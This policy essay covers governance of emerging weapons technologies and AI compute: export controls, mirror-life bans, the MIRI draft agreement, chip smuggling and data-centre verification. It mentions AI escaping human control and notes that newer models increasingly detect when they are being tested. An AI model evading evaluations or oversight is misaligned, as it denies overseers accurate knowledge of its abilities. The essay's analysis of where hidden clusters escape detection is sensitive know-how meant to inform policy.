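Governments have also tried to single out new technologies before they mature. A 2018 American law told the Commerce Department to identify emerging technologies essential to national security. The department began with 14 broad categories, including AI and biotechnology, but ended up controlling only narrow items within them. In one early case, it put software that automatically analyses satellite images in a temporary category for items on no other list. Controls in that category lapse after a year unless officials renew them or list the item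 permanently. This seems a good design because it lets a government act at once but forces it to review the control later.

The controls on hacking tools show the danger of writing rules too quickly. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, agreed to restrict products that create or control "intrusion software". Security researchers protested that the wording could also require them to get a licence before telling a foreign company about a flaw in its program. Members narrowed the rule in 2017, and the United States put its version into effect in March 2022. The delay of more than eight years did harm, but the original wording might have hurt defenders more than attackers.

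### Bans made before wide use

A few treaties have banned a weapon before most armies had it. The Environmental Modification Convention of 1977 forbids hostile use of techniques that alter the environment on a large scale. From 1967 to 1972, the United States had seeded clouds over south-east Asia to make rain that would wash out enemy supply routes, with doubtful results. Governments therefore knew that there was military interest in weather as a weapon and that it did not work very well, so they gave up very little by banning it. The ban covers only effects that are widespread, long-lasting or severe, and it allows research. No government is known to have had an effective weapon of this type since, so the convention has never been tested against one.

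Blinding lasers are a better test, because the technology worked. Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue in 1986. By 1995 a Chinese company was advertising a laser that could damage soldiers' eyes, and the US Army was close to fielding one. The United States cancelled its weapon that October, as governments were adopting a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that banned blinding lasers. The protocol covers lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It allows laser range-finders and target markers, even though these may accidentally blind people.

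China and the United States therefore gave up weapons they could have used. Lasers have since become much cheaper, and blinding has not become a normal way to fight. But armies had other ways to disable soldiers and worried that their own troops could be blinded. A weapon that offered a decisive advantage would be harder to renounce.

Members of the same convention have had much more trouble regulating autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human control. They first discussed these weapons in 2014. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), they agreed on 21 November 2026 to spend two more years developing an instrument, but left open whether it would be legally binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel did not, and the convention requires agreement from all 128 members,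 according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years*. If the talks finish on time, they will have taken about 14 years. Several armies already have such weapons.

### Mirror life

The most ambitious current attempt to stop something before it exists concerns mirror life. Like hands, many biological molecules can exist in left and right versions, which have the same parts but do not fit on top of each other. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, while most of its important sugars are right-handed. A mirror organism would instead use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars.

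Immune systems recognise molecules partly by shape, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains that such a bacterium could use fewer nutrients, but might also escape the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria. It could plausibly cause lethal infections in many species, including humans, and most antibiotics would probably do little against it.

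In December 2024 a group of scientists set out these dangers in the journal *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. Several of them had previously regarded creating a mirror organism as a long-term goal of their field. They thought it was at least a decade away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives a range of 10 to 30 years. AI might shorten that. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in January 2026 that a model more powerful than any then available could bring a mirror bacterium considerably closer.

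Much of the danger is inferred from known biology. Nobody can confirm how a mirror bacterium would spread without making one, which a ban would forbid. The case for a ban is that the possible harm outweighs the benefits, which are small. Mirror-image molecules are useful in medicine, and more than 20 approved drugs contain at least one right-handed amino acid, but making them does not require a living mirror organism.

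Institutions have responded to the prospect of mirror organisms fairly quickly by the usual standards. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called the risks "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum to develop rules. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has called for a worldwide moratorium. In July the United States classed the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, which cannot receive federal money. Scientists and policymakers met in Singapore in September to work on recommendations. As of late 2026, however, no binding global ban exists, and rules tied to public funding mostly do not cover privately funded work.

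The general-purpose criterion would not fill the gap. The Biological Weapons Convention would already cover a mirror bacterium made as a weapon, but not one that a scientist made out of curiosity, because that purpose would be peaceful. The scientist's bacterium might do just as much harm, so a rule would have to ban the organism itself.

Scientists disagree about how early such a rule should apply, because the research that leads towards a mirror bacterium also produces medicines. The Straits Times article favours increasing scrutiny in stages as research gets closer. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises an analysis from the research organisation RAND, which finds few reliable early warning signs and concludes that rules that adapt to the science would give little protection. If RAND is right, regulators may not know which stage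 the research has reached. It would then be safer to set the limit well before the research becomes dangerous and loosen it if later findings are reassuring.

So far, researchers have given up pursuing mirror life, a scientific achievement that none of them could have reached soon. Cara (2026) reports in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that many scientists expect the technology to arrive eventually. Their restraint will be tested when a laboratory is a year from success, or if a government decides, as RAND fears one might, that it could control mirror life as a weapon.

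### How a regime could look ahead

The obvious tool is a scientific advisory board. The mirror-life brief shows what one can do when the evidence is public. But in 2013, five years before the Salisbury poisonings, the chemical weapons inspectorate's advisers said they had too little information to comment on whether Novichok agents existed. Governments that knew more had not told them. An advisory board therefore needs members with security clearances and a way to receive secret evidence.

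Pan and Cheng want the International Atomic Energy Agency and the body that monitors nuclear tests to set up AI advisory boards. They argue that the agency cannot update its guidance as fast as AI changes and has no mandate to monitor AI models. They also want governments to affirm that Resolution 1540, which already obliges every country to keep weapons of mass destruction from private groups, covers help from AI. That would be cheap and need no new treaty.

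Their larger proposal is a global tax on AI, based on how much each model could help with such weapons when tested. The tax could rise as soon as a test revealed a new danger, with no need to agree on a list first. But Pan and Cheng accept that the risk may be impossible to measure precisely, and a developer willing to pay the tax could still release the model.

Structured surveys of experts can also help, and a regime could repeat Bajema and Zarka's every year. They assumed that AI can help directly only with work that somebody has turned into data or automated. The regime could therefore pay special attention to any stage of weapons development that had recently become digital. Specialists in existing weapons may still miss a new kind, as the Soviet list of 1977 suggests.

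Testing frontier models before release gives a more direct warning. Most current tests cover known weapons, and testers cannot write the correct answers for an unknown one. They could instead use harmless examples to measure general abilities that many new weapons would require, such as predicting how an unfamiliar molecule behaves or managing a long laboratory project. The advisory board could use a sudden jump in these abilities to decide where to look, though the jump would not identify a weapon.

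Some of this work has to be secret. Since 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge, partly because only officials with clearances know which answers are dangerous. Other countries have little reason to trust a secret American finding that a foreign company must withhold its model. Joint teams could repeat the test without seeing every detail behind it.

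### Warnings that spread the idea

Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for true information that could cause harm if it spreads. A search for future weapons is likely to produce information hazards. For example, the drug-discovery model that generated 40,000 possible toxins was part of an exercise meant to warn people about misuse.

Public warnings about a weapon can alert violent groups to it. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a senior figure in al-Qaeda, wrote to a colleague that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Aum Shinrikyo's leader, by contrast, dismissed such warnings as a trick. Nobody can be sure how a violent group will respond to them.

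Silence can also reveal a secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Silence also delays protection. In 2009 the State Department told American diplomats to avoid discussing the Soviet chemist's account of Novichok agents. That may have kept a few people from learning about the agents, but it also helped keep the agents off the schedules until after the Salisbury poisoning.

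How much to publish should depend on how close the weapon is and how many people could make it. Mirror life is probably at least a decade away and would take large-scale investment, so a public warning gives regulators time to act with almost no benefit to a lone attacker. RAND also considers secrecy about it infeasible and destabilising, because the materials and skills are already spread around the world. If a small group could make a weapon next month, officials should warn the suppliers and developers who can block it, and publish only the broad class and the new rule. Listing whole families of items also helps here, because the entry does not reveal which item caused the alarm.

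### From first warning to permanent rule

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model and finds that it can help design a type of toxin that no list covers. A regime built for AI might handle the case as follows.

| Stage | Deadline | Action | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Day 0 | The developer tells a standing technical panel in confidence and holds back the model | – |
| First check | Day 10 | Cleared experts from several countries decide whether the result meets a trigger agreed in advance | The case moves on |
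| Temporary control | Day 30 | Members restrict every model that passes the same test, and alert suppliers of any scarce ingredient | The control starts |
| Full assessment | Day 90 | Independent teams repeat the test, and the panel publishes a summary without technical details | The control continues |
| Vote | Month 9 | Members make the rule permanent, narrow it or drop it | The control ends at month 12 |
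| Permanent rule | Month 12 | National laws take over from the temporary control | – |

The first three deadlines are based on the lag of about three or four months between closed and open-weight models on general tests. Temporary control at day 30 would leave at least two months before a comparable open-weight model was likely to appear. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, it would be down about 17 per cent by day 30. The control has to apply to every model that passes the test, because a rule naming only the first would not affect the company that caught up in April.

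The last column is meant to deal with deadlock. A government that wants the technology cannot block the temporary control by refusing to vote, and the panel cannot keep a mistaken control in place for ever. Opponents could still stall for a year, so the final vote should require a large majority rather than consensus. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, is a precedent. If its members cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that includes most rich and most developing countries can tighten limits on chemicals already covered, and the result binds all members. Governments might be less willing to accept such a rule for military technology.

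Many warnings would be false alarms. Suppose the panel receives 40 serious warnings a year, two of them real. If the first check catches both but wrongly flags a tenth of the others, the regime will impose about six temporary controls a year, four of them unnecessary. Developers might tolerate a two-month delay while independent teams repeat a test, but they would be much less likely to report problems if each warning delayed them by a year. The panel should therefore be able to lift a control as soon as the full assessment finds no danger.

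Not every threat needs this pace. About 19 months passed between the *Science* article on mirror life and the American ban on federal funding, a tolerable delay given a decade's notice. For an AI capability, the sequence works only if somebody runs the test before release. After an open release, the temporary control on day 30 could cover only ingredients and suppliers.

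## What would the rules have to control as AI gets cheaper?

Regulators can test a model before release only if they know somebody is training it. To find out, they need something to count, such as chips, arithmetic operations or researchers, and all of these get harder to count as AI gets cheaper. Two proposals from 2025 describe in detail what governments could control, but they have different aims.

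### Two designs with different purposes

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes keeping dangerous AI away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect the threat of sabotage to stop the great powers from racing for a decisive lead, and they don't ask those powers to stop improving AI. They reserve nonproliferation for actors who are harder to deter.

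"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes a nonproliferation plan with three parts. Compute security means knowing where high-end AI chips are and preventing smuggling. Information security protects model weights and sensitive research from theft. AI security uses safeguards to detect and block malicious use, much as DNA suppliers refuse suspicious orders.

The plan's chip rules borrow from controls on enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence that named the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Buyers with good records could earn exemptions if they reported every resale or move. Officials would visit data centres and use tamper-evident cameras to confirm between visits that the chips were still there. They would also check the disposal of old chips so that nobody could declare a working chip broken and then sell it.

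Hendrycks and colleagues argue that these controls would greatly limit rogue actors because compute largely determines what a model can do. They cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between training compute and benchmark performance. This is good evidence that whoever has the most chips will have the best model, but weaker evidence that a group with few chips will stay harmless, because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling and a group that downloads a model doesn't have to train one.

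*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping everyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence. The draft, written at MIRI, defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues mainly fear that such a system would escape human control, and they think the halt might have to last for decades.

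They expect a halt to reduce misuse as well, but did not choose their limits for that purpose. A model far short of superintelligence might still help a novice make a biological weapon. The agreement could therefore fully achieve its aim and still allow models that give the novice all the help they need.

### The draft agreement's rules

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The draft's main limits are as follows.

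| Activity | Size or type | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training a model | Above 10^22 and up to 10^24 FLOP | Advance approval, approved methods only, monitoring |
| Training a model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of models older than the agreement | Above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Owning a chip cluster | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Registration, in a monitored facility |
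| Making AI chips | All new chips | Tracking from the factory onwards |
| Research | Work that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train, or that undermines monitoring | Monitoring or a ban |

The training limits use FLOP because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The ban at 10^24 FLOP would rule out some models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model that took about three times that much compute. Scher and colleagues think models below the limit would be safe with 2025 training methods, and they want a margin in case methods improve. They point out that earlier treaties have also set limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

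Before starting a run in the monitored range, a developer would have to show inspectors the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Officials would also learn what abilities a given amount of compute now produces, which they need to know to update the limits. Officials could exempt uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. Models trained with less than 10^22 FLOP had so far seemed harmless, so small developers could carry on without permission.

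The separate limit of 10^23 FLOP deals with existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, many of them open-weight. The draft assumes that governments can't stop people from running those models, so the limit is meant to stop anyone from improving them much.

Governments would have 120 days to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities, and would then update their registers every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would be affected. A lower limit would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think investigators could find data centres with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult.

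The cluster limit also supports the training limits. An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, a common format for training. Sixteen of them running at 40 per cent of that speed would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and five years to perform 10^24. MIRI's figures are 7.3 days and two years, because it assumes 50 per cent utilisation and a less precise number format that doubles the chips' speed. On either set of assumptions, someone with an unregistered cluster could reach the monitored range within weeks, but would need about two to five years to reach the ban.

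Chip tracking is meant to prevent anyone from secretly building new clusters. It would follow each chip from the factory through sale and delivery to a monitored facility. A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members would not sell chips or chipmaking machines to countries outside the agreement, and they could cap yearly chip production so that no country could build up a large stock and then leave. The rules for chipmaking machines are stricter than those for chips because a chip is useful for a few years, but a factory can keep producing for many.

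The research limits cover general training methods that greatly improve AI or cut its cost, training spread across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips or ways to make them. Researchers could still work on particular uses such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery.

### How a fixed threshold erodes

Suppose a government wants to prevent people from training a model with some dangerous ability, which currently takes 10^24 FLOP. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a compute threshold must fall to 10^24 / r^t FLOP after t years to keep blocking the same ability. After two years, it would have to be about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP if r is 3, or 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP if r is 20.

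| Yearly fall in compute needed | Threshold needed after two years | Time for 16 H100s to reach it | Cluster limit that would keep that time at five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^24 FLOP | 5 years | 16 H100s |
| 3x | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | About 7 months | 1.8 H100s |
| 6x | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP | 51 days | 0.4 of an H100 |
| 20x | 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP | Under 5 days | 0.04 of an H100 |

After two years at 20x a year, the threshold would need to be lower than the level at which the draft's monitoring starts. A developer could then train the once-forbidden model without breaking a rule or telling anyone. To prevent this through the cluster limit, a government would have to register anything faster than 0.04 of an H100, including high-end gaming computers.

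Toner warns that as AI gets cheaper, controls on a fixed level of ability must become steadily more invasive. Scher and colleagues agree with much of her reasoning. They doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers at all, and think it would be wrong to try. But they would stop the research that makes the capability cheaper, while Toner would prepare for the capability to spread.

The draft assumes progress of 3x a year, but Scher's own forecast of catch-up progress was about 20x. The compute needed would fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in just over four years at 3x, and in a year and a half at 20x. The fall might slow at smaller scales if, as some of the evidence suggests, better algorithms help large training runs more than small ones, but a treaty shouldn't depend on that.

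### Limits on research

The draft limits research partly because of steady progress, but also because a single discovery can suddenly reduce the compute AI needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced it by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at the older rate. Officials might notice a steady decline in time to lower the thresholds, but a sudden one could give them no warning. Somebody might also find an approach to AI that needs few specialised chips, which would make limits on chips nearly useless.

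Whether governments could enforce research limits depends on how many people can do the research. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Governments could plausibly track that many people, but about 70,000 attend the main AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI. Frontier research takes enormous experiments that few companies can afford, whereas a small university group might well find a cheaper way to train a small model. The limits therefore look easier to enforce against superintelligence than against the cheap models that matter most for misuse.

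American nuclear law offers a precedent: since 1946 it has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen working alone. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates free speech. Bomb design also has hardly any commercial use, while improvements to AI training are valuable to thousands of companies. A method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a general one, and officials would have to allow the first use and ban the second.

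Some progress would continue even under strict limits on research. If the limits cut efficiency gains to 1.2x a year, the compute needed for a fixed ability would still fall about 38-fold in twenty years. Research limits could give us much more time, but the thresholds would still have to fall.

AI models may eventually do much of the research. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models didn't obviously seem capable of advancing AI research much. Models have improved a great deal since, so somebody would have to recheck that judgement before governments relied on it. If people can find better training methods by running an existing model, governments would have to monitor how people use models as well as track human researchers. The draft describes monitoring use as more invasive than monitoring training.

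### Other ways to resist the erosion

Governments have several other options, most of which would work alongside research limits.

| Measure | How it resists erosion | Effect on models already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds that tighten on a schedule | The limit falls as training gets cheaper | None on their use, though a limit on further training could slow improvements |
| Triggers based on measured ability | The rule covers any model that passes a test, however cheaply its developer trained it | Tests can show which ones are dangerous, but nobody can recall them |
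| Limits on chip stocks | People have less hardware for training and experiments | Large models become harder to run at scale, but small ones still run on ordinary computers |
| Secrecy about algorithms | Followers catch up more slowly | None |
| Security for weights | Thieves can't skip the cost of training | None |
| Rules on open release | Fewer people get new models | None |

A schedule requires officials to guess the rate of progress in advance. If they assume 6x a year and it turns out to be 20x, the threshold will be 11 times too high after two years. If they make the opposite mistake, they will ban a lot of harmless training. The draft has no automatic schedule. The head of its technical body can lower a limit at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the agreement's governing council approves it. Officials only ever loosened the American computer thresholds of the 1990s,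 so a safer default would be for the limits to fall every year unless members voted to stop them.

Measuring a model's abilities directly avoids having to guess them from compute, but developers can only test a model once they have trained it, and by then its weights can be stolen. The two methods work better together, since a compute threshold can determine who has to run tests and the results can determine which models need restrictions. Officials could also use tests in the monitored range to track how fast the compute needed for a given level of ability is falling. If a model trained with 10^23 FLOP in 2028 matched one trained with 10^24 in 2026, they would know that the requirement had fallen tenfold in two years. This method stops working once dangerous training takes less than 10^22 FLOP, the bottom of the monitored range, because officials can no longer see it.

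Limiting the stock of chips may gain little time, because a single year of tenfold progress would make up for the loss of 90 per cent of a group's chips. The limits might achieve more by slowing research, since experiments need chips too. They would do little about downloaded models. The draft lets people keep up to 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory in an unmonitored cluster, and a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Somebody with half a million dollars to spend on chips could therefore run a very large open-weight model at home without breaking the cluster rule.

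Keeping algorithms secret might give the regulator an extra year or so, but it would also make the regulator's job harder, because outside researchers could no longer estimate how fast costs were falling. Companies would have to report their methods to officials in confidence, and those officials would become another target for spies.

Every other measure relies on keeping model weights secure, because limits on training a model become irrelevant once a thief publishes it. *Superintelligence Strategy* is somewhat inconsistent on security, because it calls for companies to keep terrorists out but also relies on rival governments being able to spy on and sabotage each other's AI projects. A security flaw that lets in a foreign intelligence agency may also let in a criminal group.

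The MIRI draft has no separate ban on publishing weights. Its training limit would keep new open-weight models fairly small, which might be enough if research had stopped but not if small models kept improving. Scher and colleagues suggest that, as an early step, the United States work with China on standards for open-weight models, covering risks such as biological weapons. Such standards would probably do more to prevent misuse in the next few years than any training threshold, because most attackers could download a model long before they could afford to train a comparable one.

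### Exports, smuggling and rented chips

Current American chip controls are meant to hold back China's armed forces and AI industry, not to keep weapons away from private groups, but they are still the best available test of whether governments can control AI chips.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. President Trump relaxed the policy in December 2025, when he agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Rules published in January 2026 limited shipments to half the number sold to American customers for domestic use, required tests by an independent laboratory in the United States and imposed a 25 per cent tariff. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained off limits.

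Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the three months to 25 October 2026, then announced in November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. Beijing was also restricting imports, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a researcher's view that China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so if engineers could connect all 600,000, the chips would perform 10^24 FLOP in about 70 minutes at 40 per cent utilisation. An agreement like MIRI's would have to cover hundreds of thousands of chips as well as clusters of 17.

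American officials have sometimes been reluctant to enforce their own restrictions. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, the official in charge of export controls pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Trump has also suggested allowing Blackwell sales in two or three years, once those chips are no longer the most advanced. Allowing those sales could make sense if the goal is to keep China a few years behind, but it would undermine a fixed-capability target, because each improvement in training methods lets old chips produce more dangerous models.

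Chips also reach China illegally. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that large-scale smuggling undermines the controls. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally diverting American servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik. American officials also suspect the Singapore-based company Megaspeed of diverting advanced Nvidia chips, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026).

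The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting that the developers trained them on Blackwell chips. If the study is right, the export ban did not stop Chinese companies from using the chips, though it may have made them more expensive. The patterns can't show whether the chips were in China or in a data centre abroad.

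Renting chips abroad has been a large gap in the controls. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate that rented foreign chips could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against foreign data centres that provide a lot of computing to companies in restricted countries. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. It took effect three days later, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works.

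### Tracking where chips go

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to add three bills on chips to the annual defence bill, though Congress still had to pass the final package. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains what each would do. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say when an administration wanted to change the export rules. The Match Act would press allies to stop selling China advanced chipmaking equipment and servicing it. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track where their advanced chips are and report suspected smuggling.

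One way to track a chip is to measure how quickly it answers a signal. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a server in Singapore sends a signal and gets the chip's answer four thousandths of a second later, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres. The owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer. Using several servers can narrow down the location. Hendrycks and colleagues expect an accuracy of tens to hundreds of kilometres, which is enough to tell Singapore from China, though perhaps not from neighbouring Malaysia. They also propose that chips limit their functions or switch off when they reach a forbidden country.

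Accounts conflict on whether chip tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has since announced that some foreign cloud companies will have to use its own tracking technology, which makes the claim of infeasibility hard to defend.

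The Chip Security Act may be weaker than its name suggests. The Commerce Department could choose location signals, but it could also accept inspections or a company's word instead. Rehman (2026), who admits to having no legal background, sensibly points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be unannounced, so a smuggler could have time to prepare. That version also gives the department up to a year to impose the first requirements.

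Location signals also don't show what a chip is doing or who is renting it. The requirement covers exported chips, so it wouldn't apply to someone who bought 16 H100s in Ohio. Chips already abroad are another gap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that on-chip controls able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop, and they propose that inspectors watch the chips in person until then.

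### China's own chips

All these American controls become less effective as China makes more of its own chips. Beijing is encouraging companies to buy domestic processors, and was willing to leave hundreds of thousands of H200s in Hong Kong to do so. Chinese factories still use foreign equipment, which is why the Match Act targets it. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. A tighter equipment ban would probably slow Chinese production for some years, but it would also give China more reason to develop its own machines.

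Chinese chips could make a fixed-capability target hard to enforce even if they are slower than Nvidia's. If a Chinese chip were a quarter as fast as an H100, 64 of them could do the work of 16 H100s. They would use more electricity and be harder to connect, but those are small obstacles for a training run of 10^22 FLOP. A limit on clusters would therefore have to cover chips from Chinese factories too, and the United States can't impose that by withholding its own products. China would have to agree to track those chips, and its commerce ministry responded to the November rule by threatening countermeasures.

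## Could violations be detected and stopped?

If China did agree to track its chips, it and the United States would each want proof that the other was tracking its chips. Diplomats call gathering such proof "verification". According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify AI agreements, it helps to know where the chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do. All of this gets harder to find out as violators need less hardware.

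### What gives a data centre away

A large data centre needs a lot of power, and it needs a lot of cooling because its chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well these clues work for detecting smaller and smaller facilities. The last column of the table shows how long each cluster, with its chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed, would take to perform 10^24 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft agreement bans training.

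| H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider might notice | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A site that is difficult to hide even with great effort | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or very large chillers on a fairly small building | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hotel or supermarket | 29 days |
| 100 | 100 kW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months |
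| 16 | 16 kW | Almost nothing | 5 years |

Satellites work well for detecting data centres of about 10 MW or more. A cluster of 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres, and few American commercial buildings of that size have a cooling tower, so one would stand out. In one test, software that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. Drones would provide more detail, but a government can refuse to let them fly over its territory.

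Electricity records have similar limits. A data centre uses roughly the same power day and night, which distinguishes it from an office but not from a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. Worldwide, an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres are above 10 MW, few enough for inspectors to visit them all, but 10,000 to 30,000 are above 100 kW. A hundred teams each inspecting two sites a week would need almost three years to visit 30,000. They could also miss a hidden cluster, because its owner would probably not identify the building as a data centre and millions of ordinary businesses use about 100 kW.

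Scher and colleagues expected detection to become difficult below about 100 chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten think it gets much worse below 10,000. They also think nobody could completely rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate relies on a single study of public images, so intelligence agencies may do better. But if they are roughly right, the draft agreement has a serious weakness against hidden medium-sized clusters. A site with a thousand H100s could look like a hotel's cooling plant from above and still break the training ban within a month.

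### Counting chips

Governments can also trace chips from the factories that make them. TSMC dominates chip manufacturing, and only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has identified the buildings that house only about 15 per cent of the total, though it was looking only for large sites.

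Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for a thousand hidden clusters of a thousand chips each. To rule out even one such cluster by accounting alone, records would have to cover 99.995 per cent of all chips.

Accounting works better for new chips than for old ones. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement began. Hidden chips would gradually wear out, although more efficient training methods would let their owner do more with those that still worked.

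### Checking how people use known chips

Once inspectors know where a cluster is, they have a good chance of controlling it. They can install tamper-evident cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and, as a last resort, cut the electricity to the whole building. Cutting the power is reliable but also stops permitted work, so researchers want checks that would stop only forbidden training.

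One way to detect violations is to repeat part of a declared training run. The developer saves the model at regular intervals and records the data used between one save and the next. Inspectors pick some intervals at random, redo the training and compare the results. If a developer had falsified 5 per cent of the intervals and inspectors repeated 50 intervals in total, they would have about a 92 per cent chance of catching at least one falsified interval. The method exposes false declarations about known chips, but it cannot find chips that the developer never declared.

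Another approach is to limit the connections between chips, because chips that train a model together have usually had to exchange much more data than chips that answer users' questions. MIRI was still investigating this approach in July 2026. Checks built into the chips are also unfinished, so inspectors would at first have to watch the chips in person.

Inspectors could know everything about the chips and still not know whether a trained model was dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons that the warheads emitted. No instrument can measure how dangerous a model is. The nearest substitute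 is to test its abilities, but tests can miss some of them, and newer models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

### Finding a small research group

Rules on research are much harder to verify than rules on large training runs. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study by his colleague Peter Barnett of the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents for about half of those innovations. Eight H100s and their cooling use roughly as much power as a home charger for an electric car. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of this size.

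That finding covers half of the innovations, which may account for much less than half of the progress. Developers report that many ideas that do well in small experiments fail at scale, so a hidden group might discover a promising method without being able to tell whether it would improve a frontier model.

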